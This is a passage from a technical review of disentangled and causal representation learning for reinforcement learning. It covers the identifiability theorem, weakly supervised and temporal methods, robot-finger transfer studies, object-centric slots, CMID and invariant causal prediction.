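A second problem remains even when the frames are perfectly balanced. As mentioned earlier, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independently drawn images alone cannot identify the true factors of arbitrary data, however many images there are.

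The simplest case has two factors, say the size of an object, z₁, and the brightness of a wall, z₂. Let both be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the density has the same form as before, and u₁ and u₂ are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a second world has u₁ and u₂ as its basic factors and draws its images by first rotating back to z₁ and z₂. It produces the same images equally often, so the two worlds cannot be told apart from their images. Yet an encoder that outputs z₁ and z₂ is perfectly disentangled in the first world and entangled in the second, where a change in u₁ alone changes both outputs.

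The general theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density. The proof converts each factor to a uniform variable and then to a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then reverses the conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the original factors, but each new factor depends on every original one. Infinitely many rotations do this, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of factors.

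DARLA's results are compatible with the theorem, which applies to arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. Any success then depends on whether the model's inductive bias fits the data, and someone has to check that fit, as people did for DARLA by looking at the images.

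### A sweep of 12,000 models

In the same study, Locatello and colleagues tested how well that fit works in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models by running six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven image datasets at six strengths of regularisation (β or its equivalent), with 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored the models with six measures of disentanglement that use the true factors.

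The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No quantity that researchers can compute without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably identified the good runs. Settings tuned on one dataset also helped little on another, doing at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, compared with about half by chance.

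The study also tested the claim that a classifier needs fewer examples to learn from a disentangled representation. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed. Locatello and colleagues name DARLA among the earlier successes but write that it is unclear whether these systems did well because of disentanglement. They are also cautious about their own negative result, because few of their models were well disentangled.

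### Breaking the symmetry

The proof covers only single images drawn independently, so it does not apply when a researcher has pairs of images and knows that only some of the factors differ within each pair. In the example above, if the object grows while the wall stays the same, (z₁, z₂) goes from (1, 1) to (3, 1). In the rotated coordinates, the same change goes from (0, 1.41) to (1.41, 2.83), so both numbers change. Training an encoder to explain such pairs by changing as few latents as possible therefore favors the true axes.

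Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, turned this into a theorem and a method. The theorem requires knowing how many factors change in each pair, though not which ones, and the set of shared factors must vary enough between pairs to single out each factor. The method, Ada-GVAE, estimates how many factors change. It encodes both images, measures how much the two distributions for each latent differ, and treats a latent as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences. It then replaces the two distributions for each shared latent with their average, which forces the encoder to store one common value.

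On five datasets, one of them photographs of a real robot, 6,000 weakly supervised models consistently outperformed 9,000 unsupervised ones. The training loss was enough to choose good models without labels. Locatello and colleagues also trained classifiers on data with one nuisance factor held constant, such as images of only red objects, and tested them on data with all the other values of that factor. Accuracy was often lower than in an ordinary test but clearly better than guessing, and it tended to be higher with more disentangled encoders.

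The researchers drew the pairs from datasets with known factors, which they resampled independently. If fruit and room always changed together, no pair would separate them. Correlated factors need a different approach, such as CMID, discussed later.

Consecutive video frames can provide similar pairs without extra work. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) presents evidence that changes between frames of natural video are sparse, meaning that most factors barely change and a few change a lot. Sparse changes line up with the true axes, whereas Gaussian changes that are equally large in every direction would look the same after a rotation. Under its assumptions, the paper's method recovers the factors up to their order and sign.

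*Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* describes Temporal Disentanglement (TED), which uses the sequences of observations that reinforcement learning already produces. TED trains a classifier to tell consecutive pairs of representations from other pairs, comparing each feature separately. Unlike DARLA's encoder, TED's learns alongside the policy and needs no special pretraining frames. Agents with TED adapted faster to new colours than the same agents without it, but they continued to train after the change, so this was not a zero-shot result.

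An agent's actions offer another way to break the symmetry. BISCUIT, a 2023 method by Lippe and colleagues, assumes that at each step the agent either interacts with a given variable or does not. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that variables are identifiable if each has its own pattern of interactions. This takes at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions for n variables, or eight for 100 variables. Two variables cannot be separated if every action affects them together.

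These replies hold up better in theory than in experiments. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a real light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. Five known settings determined each image, and a model trained with labels could recover them reliably. They then tried three methods that don't use labels, one based on interventions (deliberate changes to the settings), one on several simultaneous views and one on changes over time. None recovered the settings consistently. The intervention method's estimates had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images of the apparatus, but only 0.29 on real ones. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the light and the camera.

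More recently, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* that a group of variables can be separated from the rest even when its members cannot be told apart, provided that interventions affect the group in enough different ways and nothing outside the group influences it. They tested this on images of a simulated robot arm. When the data met the stricter assumptions of earlier theory, a label-free method estimated the six joint angles about as well as a supervised method with labels for 5% of the data.

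Continuous video broke several assumptions of the new theorem, but the latents reserved for the joints still explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% after training on reconstruction alone. The full representation lost some information, falling from 77% to 67%. Acartürk and colleagues kept the lighting, background and camera positions fixed, so they did not test whether the separation holds when such nuisance factors change.

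## A robot-finger study of whether disentanglement matters

DARLA's results left open whether disentanglement itself helped the agents or merely accompanied something else that did. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues examined this with 240 encoders and 11,520 policies in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021). After controlling for how much useful information each encoder preserved, they found that disentanglement had no clear effect on how well a policy performed with new colours.

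### The encoders and the tasks

The agent controls a three-jointed robot finger above a bowl-shaped stage that holds a cube. In the reaching task, the finger has to touch the cube, which is in a different place in each episode. In the pushing task, it has to move the cube to a goal position.

Träuble and colleagues first trained the encoders on simulated images in which seven factors varied: the three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and two position coordinates. Half of the encoders were β-VAEs, and half were Ada-GVAEs, the weakly supervised models that learn from pairs of images. They trained 120 encoders with each method, covering every combination of three values of β (1, 2 and 4), two schedules for phasing in the penalty, training images with and without added noise, and ten random seeds. The encoders ranged from entangled to almost perfectly disentangled.

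The researchers then froze the encoders and trained policies on their output with SAC. Each policy received the encoder's ten latents and the finger's true joint angles and velocities, so the encoder only had to supply the cube's position and rotation. They trained 20 reaching policies on each of the 240 encoders and 10 pushing policies on each of 96 encoders, 5,760 in all, then repeated everything with a form of regularisation described below. All the reaching policies scored nearly perfectly in training, and almost all the pushing policies learned their task satisfactorily.

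### Colours new to the policy, colours new to the encoder

The encoders trained on images of cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of those colours. This allowed two kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) test. In the OOD1 test, the cube has a colour that was in the encoder's training data but not the policy's. OOD2 tests include something that was in neither's training data.

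The study used seven test environments. Three had a cube, one in the policy's training colours, one in OOD1 colours and one in colours new to both the encoder and the policy. Three more used the same sets of colours but replaced the cube with a sphere, which was in none of the training images. The last was the real robot, where even a cube in a training colour counts as OOD2 because camera images differ so much from simulated ones.

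The simulator picked the cube's colour at random in every training episode, so colour was uncorrelated with where the cube was or which action would be rewarded. This made it an irrelevant nuisance factor like the drifting clouds, rather than a spurious feature like the blue room. The study therefore tests robustness to unfamiliar values, but not to a broken correlation.

### A weak link that disappeared

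Träuble and colleagues scored the encoders with four standard disentanglement measures, computed from the true factors, and calculated rank correlations between these scores and the policies' reward. For reaching without regularisation, three of the measures correlated with OOD1 reward at 0.12 to 0.24 at the end of training. The fourth, modularity, which measures how far each latent responds to only one factor, correlated at −0.30. In the OOD2 tests, they found no significant link between disentanglement and reward on either task.

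Even the weak positive correlations might be due to informativeness rather than disentanglement. More disentangled encoders also tend to be more informative, meaning that a small network can predict the true factors more accurately from their output. A policy that receives better information about the cube will probably do better whether or not the encoder separates the factors.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose there are ten disentangled encoders, eight of them informative, and ten entangled encoders, two of them informative. Suppose also that policies succeed 90% of the time with an informative encoder and 70% of the time with an uninformative one, and that disentanglement has no effect at all. The averages are then:

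- disentangled: (8 × 90 + 2 × 70) / 10 = 86%
- entangled: (2 × 90 + 8 × 70) / 10 = 74%

Disentangled and entangled encoders both reach 90% when they are informative and 70% when they are uninformative. Disentanglement appears to add 12 percentage points only when the informative and uninformative encoders are pooled.

Real encoders do not fall neatly into two groups, so the researchers predicted each encoder's reward from the five encoders closest to it in informativeness. They subtracted this prediction from the actual reward and correlated the difference with disentanglement. The three positive correlations fell to between 0.01 and 0.10, while the negative correlation for modularity barely changed, at −0.28.

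Before the adjustment for informativeness, disentanglement also seemed to speed up learning. After 20,000 of the 400,000 training steps, the same three measures had correlations of 0.28 to 0.40 with reward in the training colours, but the adjustment made these slightly negative. At the end of training, correlations of 0.19 to 0.26 remained after the adjustment. However, the adjusted reward still had a correlation of 0.17 with informativeness, so the adjustment had not completely removed its influence.

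The adjusted figures may also understate the benefit of disentanglement. They help in choosing between two equally informative encoders. But if separating the factors is part of what makes them easy for a small network to read, then disentanglement helps partly by increasing informativeness, and adjusting for informativeness removes a real benefit. Deciding whether to train for disentanglement at all requires the unadjusted figures, although these were small.

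### Letting the policy exploit separate slots

An obvious objection is that an ordinary policy network won't necessarily exploit a disentangled input. Its first layer mixes all ten latents, and nothing discourages it from giving some weight to colour, as in the earlier example of the fruit and room weights.

Träuble and colleagues repeated all their policy training with L1 regularisation on the policy's first layer. This adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the layer's weights, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero. With a disentangled encoder, the policy could ignore colour by zeroing the weights on one latent. An entangled encoder spreads colour over latents that also carry the cube's position, so the policy cannot ignore colour without losing some information about position.

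Regularisation improved results under both kinds of shift, most of all in the OOD1 test. It barely reduced training reward for reaching, but reduced it considerably for pushing. The improvement had no clear connection to disentanglement. Policies with the most disentangled encoders sometimes did better on average, but the differences were within the margin of error.

### Cheap tests that predict transfer

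The best predictor of transfer was a smaller test involving the same shift. For each encoder, the researchers trained simple networks to predict the true factors from its output, using images with only some of the colours. They then measured the networks' error on images with other colours, images with a different simulated shift, or real photographs, excluding whichever factor had been changed. This test takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to learn to reach the cube.

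When the shift was new to the encoder, the simulated version of the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with reaching reward, and 0.89 for policies with L1 regularisation. Adjusting for ordinary informativeness reduced the 0.80 to 0.59. Most of the predictive power came from how well the networks could still estimate the cube's position and rotation. Measures taken on familiar images, such as reconstruction error, predicted OOD1 reward but not OOD2 reward. A policy's training reward also failed to predict OOD2 reward.

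Adding noise to the images while training the encoder also helped in the OOD2 tests, including on the real robot. This needs no labels, whereas the factor-prediction test needs images that are labeled with the cube's true position and already contain the kind of change the robot will encounter.

Later work supports the general approach with other encoders. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) scored nine encoders pretrained on large image or video collections by how well a linear layer could recover the simulator's full state from their features. They then used the features to train robot policies by imitation learning, which copies expert demonstrations and uses no reward. Across four sets of tasks, the score's correlation with policy success averaged 0.75. The best of six alternatives, training and testing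 a policy on only five demonstrations per task, averaged 0.35. The score from simulation predicted success about as well for five of the encoders on a real robot arm.

Nine encoders is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The full state also includes lighting and material, so an encoder scores higher for recording these nuisance factors, which an invariant encoder would drop. The score therefore measures how complete a representation is, and provides little evidence about whether a policy will ignore nuisance factors.

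A quick test of a policy's features can favor the worse policy, as happened in *La-JEPA* (2026). Training a robot policy to predict future representations raised its success rate in simulation, but made it harder to predict the right action by looking up the nearest examples among the policy's internal features.

### A sphere and a real robot

Many of the robot-finger policies transferred surprisingly well. Träuble and colleagues tested 960 reaching policies with the sphere. With the training colours, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of the sphere on average, and the mean success score was about 95%, where 100% means the finger touches the object. With OOD1 colours, more than 98.5% of the policies came within 5 cm. When shape and colour were both new to the encoder, almost 70% did.

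They also ran 960 reaching policies on the real robot with a red cube, without further training or the usual randomisation of the simulator's appearance. Many scored highly. Policies that coped with new colours in simulation tended to do better on the real robot. The researchers then picked 50 policies whose encoders had good factor-prediction scores on real images, and tried them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these put the finger within 5 cm of the cube. The policies had never trained on real images, but choosing them required labelled real images. For pushing, the researchers show examples of successful episodes but give no success rate.

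### Why DARLA's result was different

Higgins and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and transfer, and several differences between the experiments could account for the conflict.

The two studies use different measures of disentanglement. DARLA's score comes from a classifier tested on new pairings of room and object, so it is closer to the factor-prediction test under a shift than to the four measures used with the robot finger. On this reading the two studies partly agree, since in both, performance on a small transfer test predicted performance on a larger one. Higgins and colleagues also did not compare encoders that were equally informative.

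The shifts also differed. In DARLA's game, training included pink rooms and cans, but never together, so a disentangled encoder would give the policy a familiar value in each slot. The robot-finger policies were tested on colours that were absent from training. Even a perfect encoder then puts an unfamiliar number in the colour slot, and whether the policy responds well is a matter of luck unless training has taught it to ignore that slot.

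The choice of learning algorithm may matter too. The agents behind DARLA's correlation used episodic control, which looks up similar past situations, and any latent that changes can spoil that lookup. A SAC policy can learn to give such a latent little weight. Disentanglement may also have had less to improve in the finger study, because the policy received the joint angles directly and needed only the cube's position and rotation from the encoder. Neither team tested which of these differences is responsible.

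The robot-finger result comes from only one type of encoder (autoencoders, frozen during policy training), one learning algorithm and one robot. Träuble and colleagues expected other encoders to show similar trends. Newer studies have tried some other encoders, but most of these studies use imitation learning, and none repeats the comparison at equal informativeness.

### Mapping unfamiliar values to familiar ones

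A newer method, Associative Latent DisentAnglement (ALDA), deals directly with unfamiliar values in the latent dimension that encodes colour. Batra and Sukhatme (2024) proposed it in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*. ALDA combines a disentangled representation with a memory of familiar values, and it trains the encoder alongside the policy instead of freezing it.

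Each latent has its own short list of stored values. When the encoder outputs a number for that latent, ALDA replaces it with an average of the stored values, weighted towards the most similar ones. Suppose the stored values for colour are −1 and 1, and a new colour produces 2.5. The policy then receives a number close to 1, as if the cube had a colour seen in training. This only works if the latents are disentangled. In an entangled representation, moving a latent towards its stored values could also change the apparent position of the cube.

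Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, tried the method on robot arms. In simulation, SAC with ALDA beat three other reinforcement learning methods by large margins when lighting, cube colour or background changed. For a real arm, they trained an imitation-learning version on 200 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and compared it with two standard imitation methods, Diffusion Policy and Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), over 20 trials per condition:

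| Condition | ALDA | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overhead lights on | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Flashlight from the left | 70% | 0% | 55% |
| Flashlight from the middle or right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grey cube | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra objects in view | 60% | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but the rival methods lacked both the disentangled representation and the memory, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. In simulation, the method failed almost completely when the table changed colour. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that it had never learned to separate table colour from object colour, because the two did not vary independently in training. Randomising the table's colour during training reduced the problem. DARLA depended on varied training data in the same way.

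### Dividing the scene into objects

Another line of work divides the scene by object instead of by factor. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes these object-centric representations as treating objects as building blocks that a system can recombine. The encoder outputs several vectors, called slots, ideally one for each object. A slot may still mix its object's colour with its shape, so the representation is not necessarily disentangled.

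The usual mechanism is slot attention. An ordinary encoder first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each small patch. A handful of slots then compete for these patches. Each slot becomes a weighted average of the patches assigned to it, and after a few rounds each tends to settle on one object or on the background. The model is trained to reconstruct the image, or the original grid of features, from the slots alone, so it needs no labels.

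*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado et al., 2026) compared frozen encoders in imitation learning. The most informative comparison is between DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and DINOSAUR\*, which adds slot attention to the same network and gives the policy ten slots instead of 196 patches. On a real robot arm, when the scene had new textures or extra objects, policies using DINOSAUR\* succeeded 28% of the time and those using DINOv2 succeeded 7% of the time. A version that learned its slots from robot videos reached 41%.

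In simulation, the advantage depended on what changed. DINOSAUR\* did better than DINOv2 with new textures (48% against 27%) and new lighting (71% against 52%), but worse with extra objects (21% against 39%). Chapin and colleagues traced these failures to slot merging, in which a new object shares a slot with the gripper or the target. Giving the robot-video version 20 slots instead of 10 raised its success with extra objects to 60%. But its success in unchanged scenes fell from 76% to about 61%, apparently because the added slots split relevant objects.

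*Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, found a similar pattern on a cheaper robot arm. Slots helped most with new textures and lighting, while Theia, an encoder without slots, performed best with extra objects.

Slots may also help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar properties, which is closer to the test in DARLA's game. Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to answer questions about images, then tested them on objects with combinations of shape, size and material that were missing from training. On one of their three image sets, slots raised accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points over the original DINOv2 features when the network answering the questions was small.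 With a larger network, slots ranged from 3 points worse to 3 points better.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network the true properties of every object, which is as good a representation as it could have. It answered almost perfectly on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on new ones dropped notably when training had covered only a small share of the possible combinations. The network had learned rules that failed on new combinations, even with a perfect representation.

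There is less evidence from reinforcement learning itself, and it is less favourable. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built a world model that represents each object separately and separates each object's position and size from its appearance. It reconstructed images of objects in two unseen combinations of shape and colour more accurately than DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent with no such structure. But on a cube-lifting task, policies trained with the new model learned to reach the cube and then struggled to grasp and lift it, and they received less reward than DreamerV3's policies.

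Ferraro and colleagues found that an object's latents began to change as the arm approached, before contact. They suspect that this interference made the policy's input unreliable just when the policy needed to grip. They used only two random seeds. They also did not test the policies on the unseen objects, so the result concerns ordinary learning, not transfer. The study does show that a representation can reconstruct new combinations well and still be a poor basis for control.

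## Separating features that are correlated in training: the CMID method

An agent that learns from its own experience rarely gets the kind of balanced images used to train DARLA's encoder. The features in its data are often correlated, but most disentanglement methods push the parts of the representation to be statistically independent. Dunion and colleagues designed CMID (Conditional Mutual Information for Disentanglement) for correlated features.

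### Why forcing independence fails

Suppose a simulated robot has body A or body B and is blue or green. Each value is equally common, but blue goes with A and green with B in 95% of episodes. Mutual information measures how much one feature reveals about another. Colour on its own carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the body leaves

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The two features therefore share about 0.71 bits of mutual information. An encoder with one slot for body and another for colour is perfectly disentangled, but a penalty on mutual information would still increase its loss because of those 0.71 bits.

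The encoder can reduce the penalty by blurring or dropping one of the features, which loses information. It can also keep all the information by storing colour in one slot and whether the colour matches the body in the other. These slots are independent, because mismatches are equally common among blue and green robots, but neither directly encodes the body. The policy has to combine them to find out which body it controls, but in training it can guess from the colour slot alone and be right 95% of the time. If the correlation reverses, that guess is wrong 95% of the time. Storing the body and whether the colour matches it would serve the policy better, but those slots would be equally independent, so the penalty does not favour them.

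Dunion and colleagues expect a simpler failure in practice. Because correlated features predict each other, the encoder puts both into the same slot. An unusual combination of the two then changes that slot, even if the policy can already handle the body.

### What CMID conditions on

CMID penalises a different quantity. For each slot n, it measures how much the other slots reveal about that slot's present value, given the slot's own previous value and the agent's last action:

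I(zₜⁿ ; zₜ⁻ⁿ | zₜ₋₁ⁿ, aₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ⁻ⁿ stands for all the slots except n. In the example, the robot's colour never changes during an episode, so the colour slot's previous value determines its current one, and the body adds no further information about it. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero, although the ordinary mutual information is 0.71 bits, and the encoder can keep separate slots for colour and body without a penalty.

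The general argument uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Two features are correlated now because of something earlier, such as how the episode began. That past affects a slot's present value only through the slot's own history and the agent's actions, so holding these fixed removes the correlation. Holding only the actions fixed would not work, because both features influence the action, and fixing a common effect makes its causes dependent. For example, if a robot brakes only when it is heavy or the road is wet, then a light robot that brakes must be on a wet road.

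Strictly, the argument requires conditioning on the slot's whole history since the start of the episode. Dunion and colleagues condition on only the latest step, because agents learned more slowly with two or three. The argument also requires that no feature directly influences another. CMID therefore encodes each frame separately instead of stacking several as usual, since a stack contains both velocity and position, and velocity affects position. The assumption holds only roughly in the experiments, because a pole's length affects how it swings.

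In theory, the penalty separates fixed features from changing ones, such as the angle of a pole, but it also does not directly separate two fixed features from each other. A slot that mixed body and colour would stay constant throughout an episode, so its conditional mutual information would be zero too. Experiments therefore have to test whether the method stops an agent from confusing body and colour.

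### How the penalty joins the learner

Conditional mutual information equals the KL divergence between two distributions. The first is the actual joint distribution of the slots and the conditioning values. In the second, slot n is independent of the remaining slots given those values.

CMID takes samples of the first from stored experience and constructs samples of the second. For each sample in a batch of 128, it finds the five others with the most similar previous value of slot n and last action. It keeps the sample's slot n and replaces the other slots with those of one of these neighbours. If slot n encodes colour and the robot is blue, the neighbours are mostly robots that were also blue at the previous step, so they mostly have body A. The swap therefore preserves the usual link between blue and body A and removes only the dependence beyond that link.

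A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real samples from swapped ones. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable by minimising

L = (α/N) Σₙ log(1 − pₙ)

where pₙ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a real sample is a swapped one, N is the number of slots (56 in the experiments), and α sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, the reinforcement learning loss first adjusts the encoder, actor and critic as usual. The discriminator then takes a step, followed by the encoder on the loss above. The procedure needs no labels, but it lengthened training runs by 67% on average.

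### Returns when the correlation changes

Dunion and colleagues used four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return is 1,000. Each task had two versions of the body, which required different policies. In cartpole, the agent swings up a pole attached to a moving cart. Version A had a narrow cart and a long pole, and version B had a wide cart and a short pole. A was blue and B was green in 95% of training episodes. One test reversed these proportions, and the other made both colours equally likely for each body.

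They added CMID to SVEA, a variant of SAC that trains the critic on both original and altered images. Besides plain SVEA, they compared it with DrQ, which averages over randomly shifted images; CURL, which trains the encoder to represent two altered copies of an image similarly; and SVEA with TED, the group's earlier disentanglement method. These are the average returns immediately after the change, with the uncorrelated test first and the reversed test second:

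| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Finger | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA + CMID | 879 / 746 | 815 / 794 | 953 / 940 | 816 / 826 |
| SVEA | 372 / 233 | 652 / 461 | 680 / 634 | 527 / 686 |
| SVEA + TED | 667 / 577 | 561 / 543 | 821 / 755 | 643 / 624 |
| CURL | 524 / 262 | 606 / 286 | 562 / 386 | 343 / 306 |
| DrQ | 522 / 201 | 653 / 417 | 872 / 843 | 532 / 532 |

CMID had the highest return in all eight tests. Outside cartpole, its returns were almost the same in both tests, as expected if the agent's behaviour depends little on colour. Dunion and colleagues report an average improvement of 77% over SVEA, but this falls to about 43% without cartpole, where the return more than tripled in the reversed test.

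Part of the gain came from learning the training task better. In the training curves, SVEA with CMID was ahead of plain SVEA on every task before the correlation changed. On cartpole, plain SVEA did not learn an optimal policy for any combination of body and colour, and it did worst on the rare combinations. Hopper is weak evidence about transfer because some of the other methods never learned a reasonable policy there, and SVEA's score of 686 has a standard error of 170.

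The best evidence that the conditioning helps comes from a version of CMID that penalised ordinary mutual information instead. On cartpole, this version did worse both in training and after the reversal. But TED, which assumes that features are independent, still improved on plain SVEA in six of the eight tests.

It is less certain that CMID disentangled the features. Standard measures of disentanglement assume independent factors, so the researchers used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects each slot. With CMID, some slots focused on the length of the pole, while plain SVEA's slots mixed many parts of the image. But in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, Dunion and Albrecht (2024) acknowledge that saliency methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

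CMID also depended on training examples that broke the correlation. On cartpole, it generalised well until the correlation reached 99%, when its performance dropped but stayed well above SVEA's. A perfect correlation, as in CoinRun, would leave no such examples to learn from. In an out-of-distribution test on cartpole with 216 colours, CMID's average return was 692, compared with 220 for SVEA, but its return on the worst colour was only 379. Dunion and colleagues did not test video backgrounds or new camera angles, and they note that a video may create correlations lasting many steps, which would require a longer history.

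### Time and cameras as other signals

*Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) introduced TED, the method mentioned earlier, which trains a classifier to distinguish consecutive pairs of observations from non-consecutive ones. Non-consecutive pairs from different episodes help the encoder learn features that stay fixed within an episode, such as colour, and those from the same episode help it learn features that move. Because the classifier scores each slot of the representation separately, it works best when each slot follows its own pattern over time.

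The guarantees behind this design assume that the factors are independent, and no existing proof covers a mixture of fixed and moving factors. TED adapted faster to unseen colours, and on many tasks it kept its returns even before further training. Disentanglement may not explain these results. On cartpole with SVEA as the base learner, TED recovered faster than CURL and DrQ even though its disentanglement score was lower (0.64, compared with 0.92 for CURL and 0.86 for DrQ).

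The later method, Multi-View Disentanglement (MVD), trains with several cameras that film the same scene. It splits each image's representation into a shared part, trained to match across cameras at the same moment, and a private part, trained to differ between cameras. At each update, the policy receives one shared part and one private part from randomly chosen cameras, so it cannot learn to depend on having every camera.

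On many simulated robot tasks, MVD agents succeeded with any single training camera, including fixed cameras from which the same learner could not learn the task at all. A rival method that combined the views succeeded with all the cameras together but failed with any one alone. MVD assumes the remaining camera was present in training, so it offers no guarantee for a new viewpoint. It would also not remove a spurious colour, because if every camera shows that the robot is blue, the colour belongs in the shared part of the representation.

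### Factored and causal methods since 2025

Several newer methods take their signal from the effects or causes of actions. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, propose Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which compares what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. If an action affects only one factor, the probabilities of all the others are the same in both cases and cancel in the ratio

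P(next state | state, action) / P(next state | state, no action)

The ratio therefore isolates the factor that the action controls, even if that factor is correlated with others. In a taxi game, where a passenger moves only when the taxi does, ACF separated the factors better than three other methods. In DoorKey, a grid world with a key and a locked door, each slot explained 57% of the variance in its matching factor on average. Without the loss based on the ratio, the average was 51%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. ACF did not recover the door's vertical position, which the agent needs but cannot change. The experiments measured only how well the method recovered factors and did not test whether a policy would cope better with a broken correlation.

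Correlated actions can also cause factors to merge. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes a model that takes video without action labels and infers a separate hidden action for each part of the scene. When two characters in a grid world always took the same actions and the model had few slots, it put both characters into one slot. It separated them when all the characters acted independently.

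The theory in *CATAL* (Cong, Yu and Lan, 2026) again assumes that the factors vary independently. The agent learns from stored data on 20 related tasks, then infers from recorded experience how a new task differs, for example in the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. CATAL penalises dependence between the slots. For each pair of samples, it also estimates which factors changed and holds the other slots constant.

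CATAL beat four rivals on each of four simulated robots, both within and beyond the training range of the factors. Beyond that range, its average return was 165 on the Ant robot, compared with 136 for the best rival. On Walker, its lead of 256 to 230 was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Removing the independence penalty reduced returns on all four robots. CATAL also led in tests that recombined familiar values, such as the mass from one training task with the friction from another, which comes close to a correlation shift. But Cong and colleagues do not report how strongly the factors were correlated in training, so the result doesn't show how much correlation CATAL can handle.

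Outside reinforcement learning, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence penalty and trains a model so that recombining its slots produces valid images. When the researchers correlated up to three pairs of factors, one standard disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80.

The strongest recent theory for correlated features concerns robots that learn from demonstrations, without reward. In *CausalWAM*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) study models that predict future video and choose actions from the same latent variables. Such a model can fit the demonstrations perfectly while its actions depend on a mixture of relevant and nuisance variables. The paper proves that, under certain technical conditions, any model that fits must use at least as many variables for each action as the demonstrator did. If training also prevents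 the model from using more in total, its actions depend only on a re-encoding of their true causes, even if these are correlated with nuisance factors. The proof requires every combination of latent values to be possible, so it too excludes perfect correlation.

In a synthetic test with 20 latent variables, of which four caused the actions, the selected variables recovered 99.6% of the variance in those four and gave almost no additional information about the other 16. Cheng and colleagues then added a selection mechanism to a large pretrained robot model, which nearly doubled its average success rate across 17 simulated household tasks. On the four tasks where the modified model did best, it succeeded 71% of the time with the full image, 60% with only the selected image patches, and 25% with the same number of random patches.

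However, the robot model departs from the theory by keeping its ordinary path from the whole image to the actions alongside the selective one, so nuisance variables can still reach the actions. The comparison also adds the selection network and the sparsity penalty together, so the penalty may not be responsible for the gain. Dunion and colleagues changed how colour correlated with body from training to testing, but Cheng and colleagues made no such change to a correlation in the robot tasks.

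## Learning what stays the same across several environments

CMID learns from a single body of experience, which must include some episodes that break the correlation. Other methods compare experience from several environments and look for features that have the same relation to reward in all of them, even if a less stable feature predicts reward better overall.

### Invariant causal prediction

The statistical method behind this idea is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Suppose a set of variables S contains all the direct causes of a target Y, so that

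Y = g(X_S, noise)

where the noise does not depend on those causes and has the same distribution in every environment. Someone can then change any variable except Y, including the causes themselves, without altering the relation between Y and its causes. The relation between Y and its effects may change, and so may the relation between Y and an incomplete set of its causes.

The main version of ICP assumes linear relations and tests every subset of the observed variables. For each subset, it fits a regression for Y and checks whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, allowing for sampling error. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

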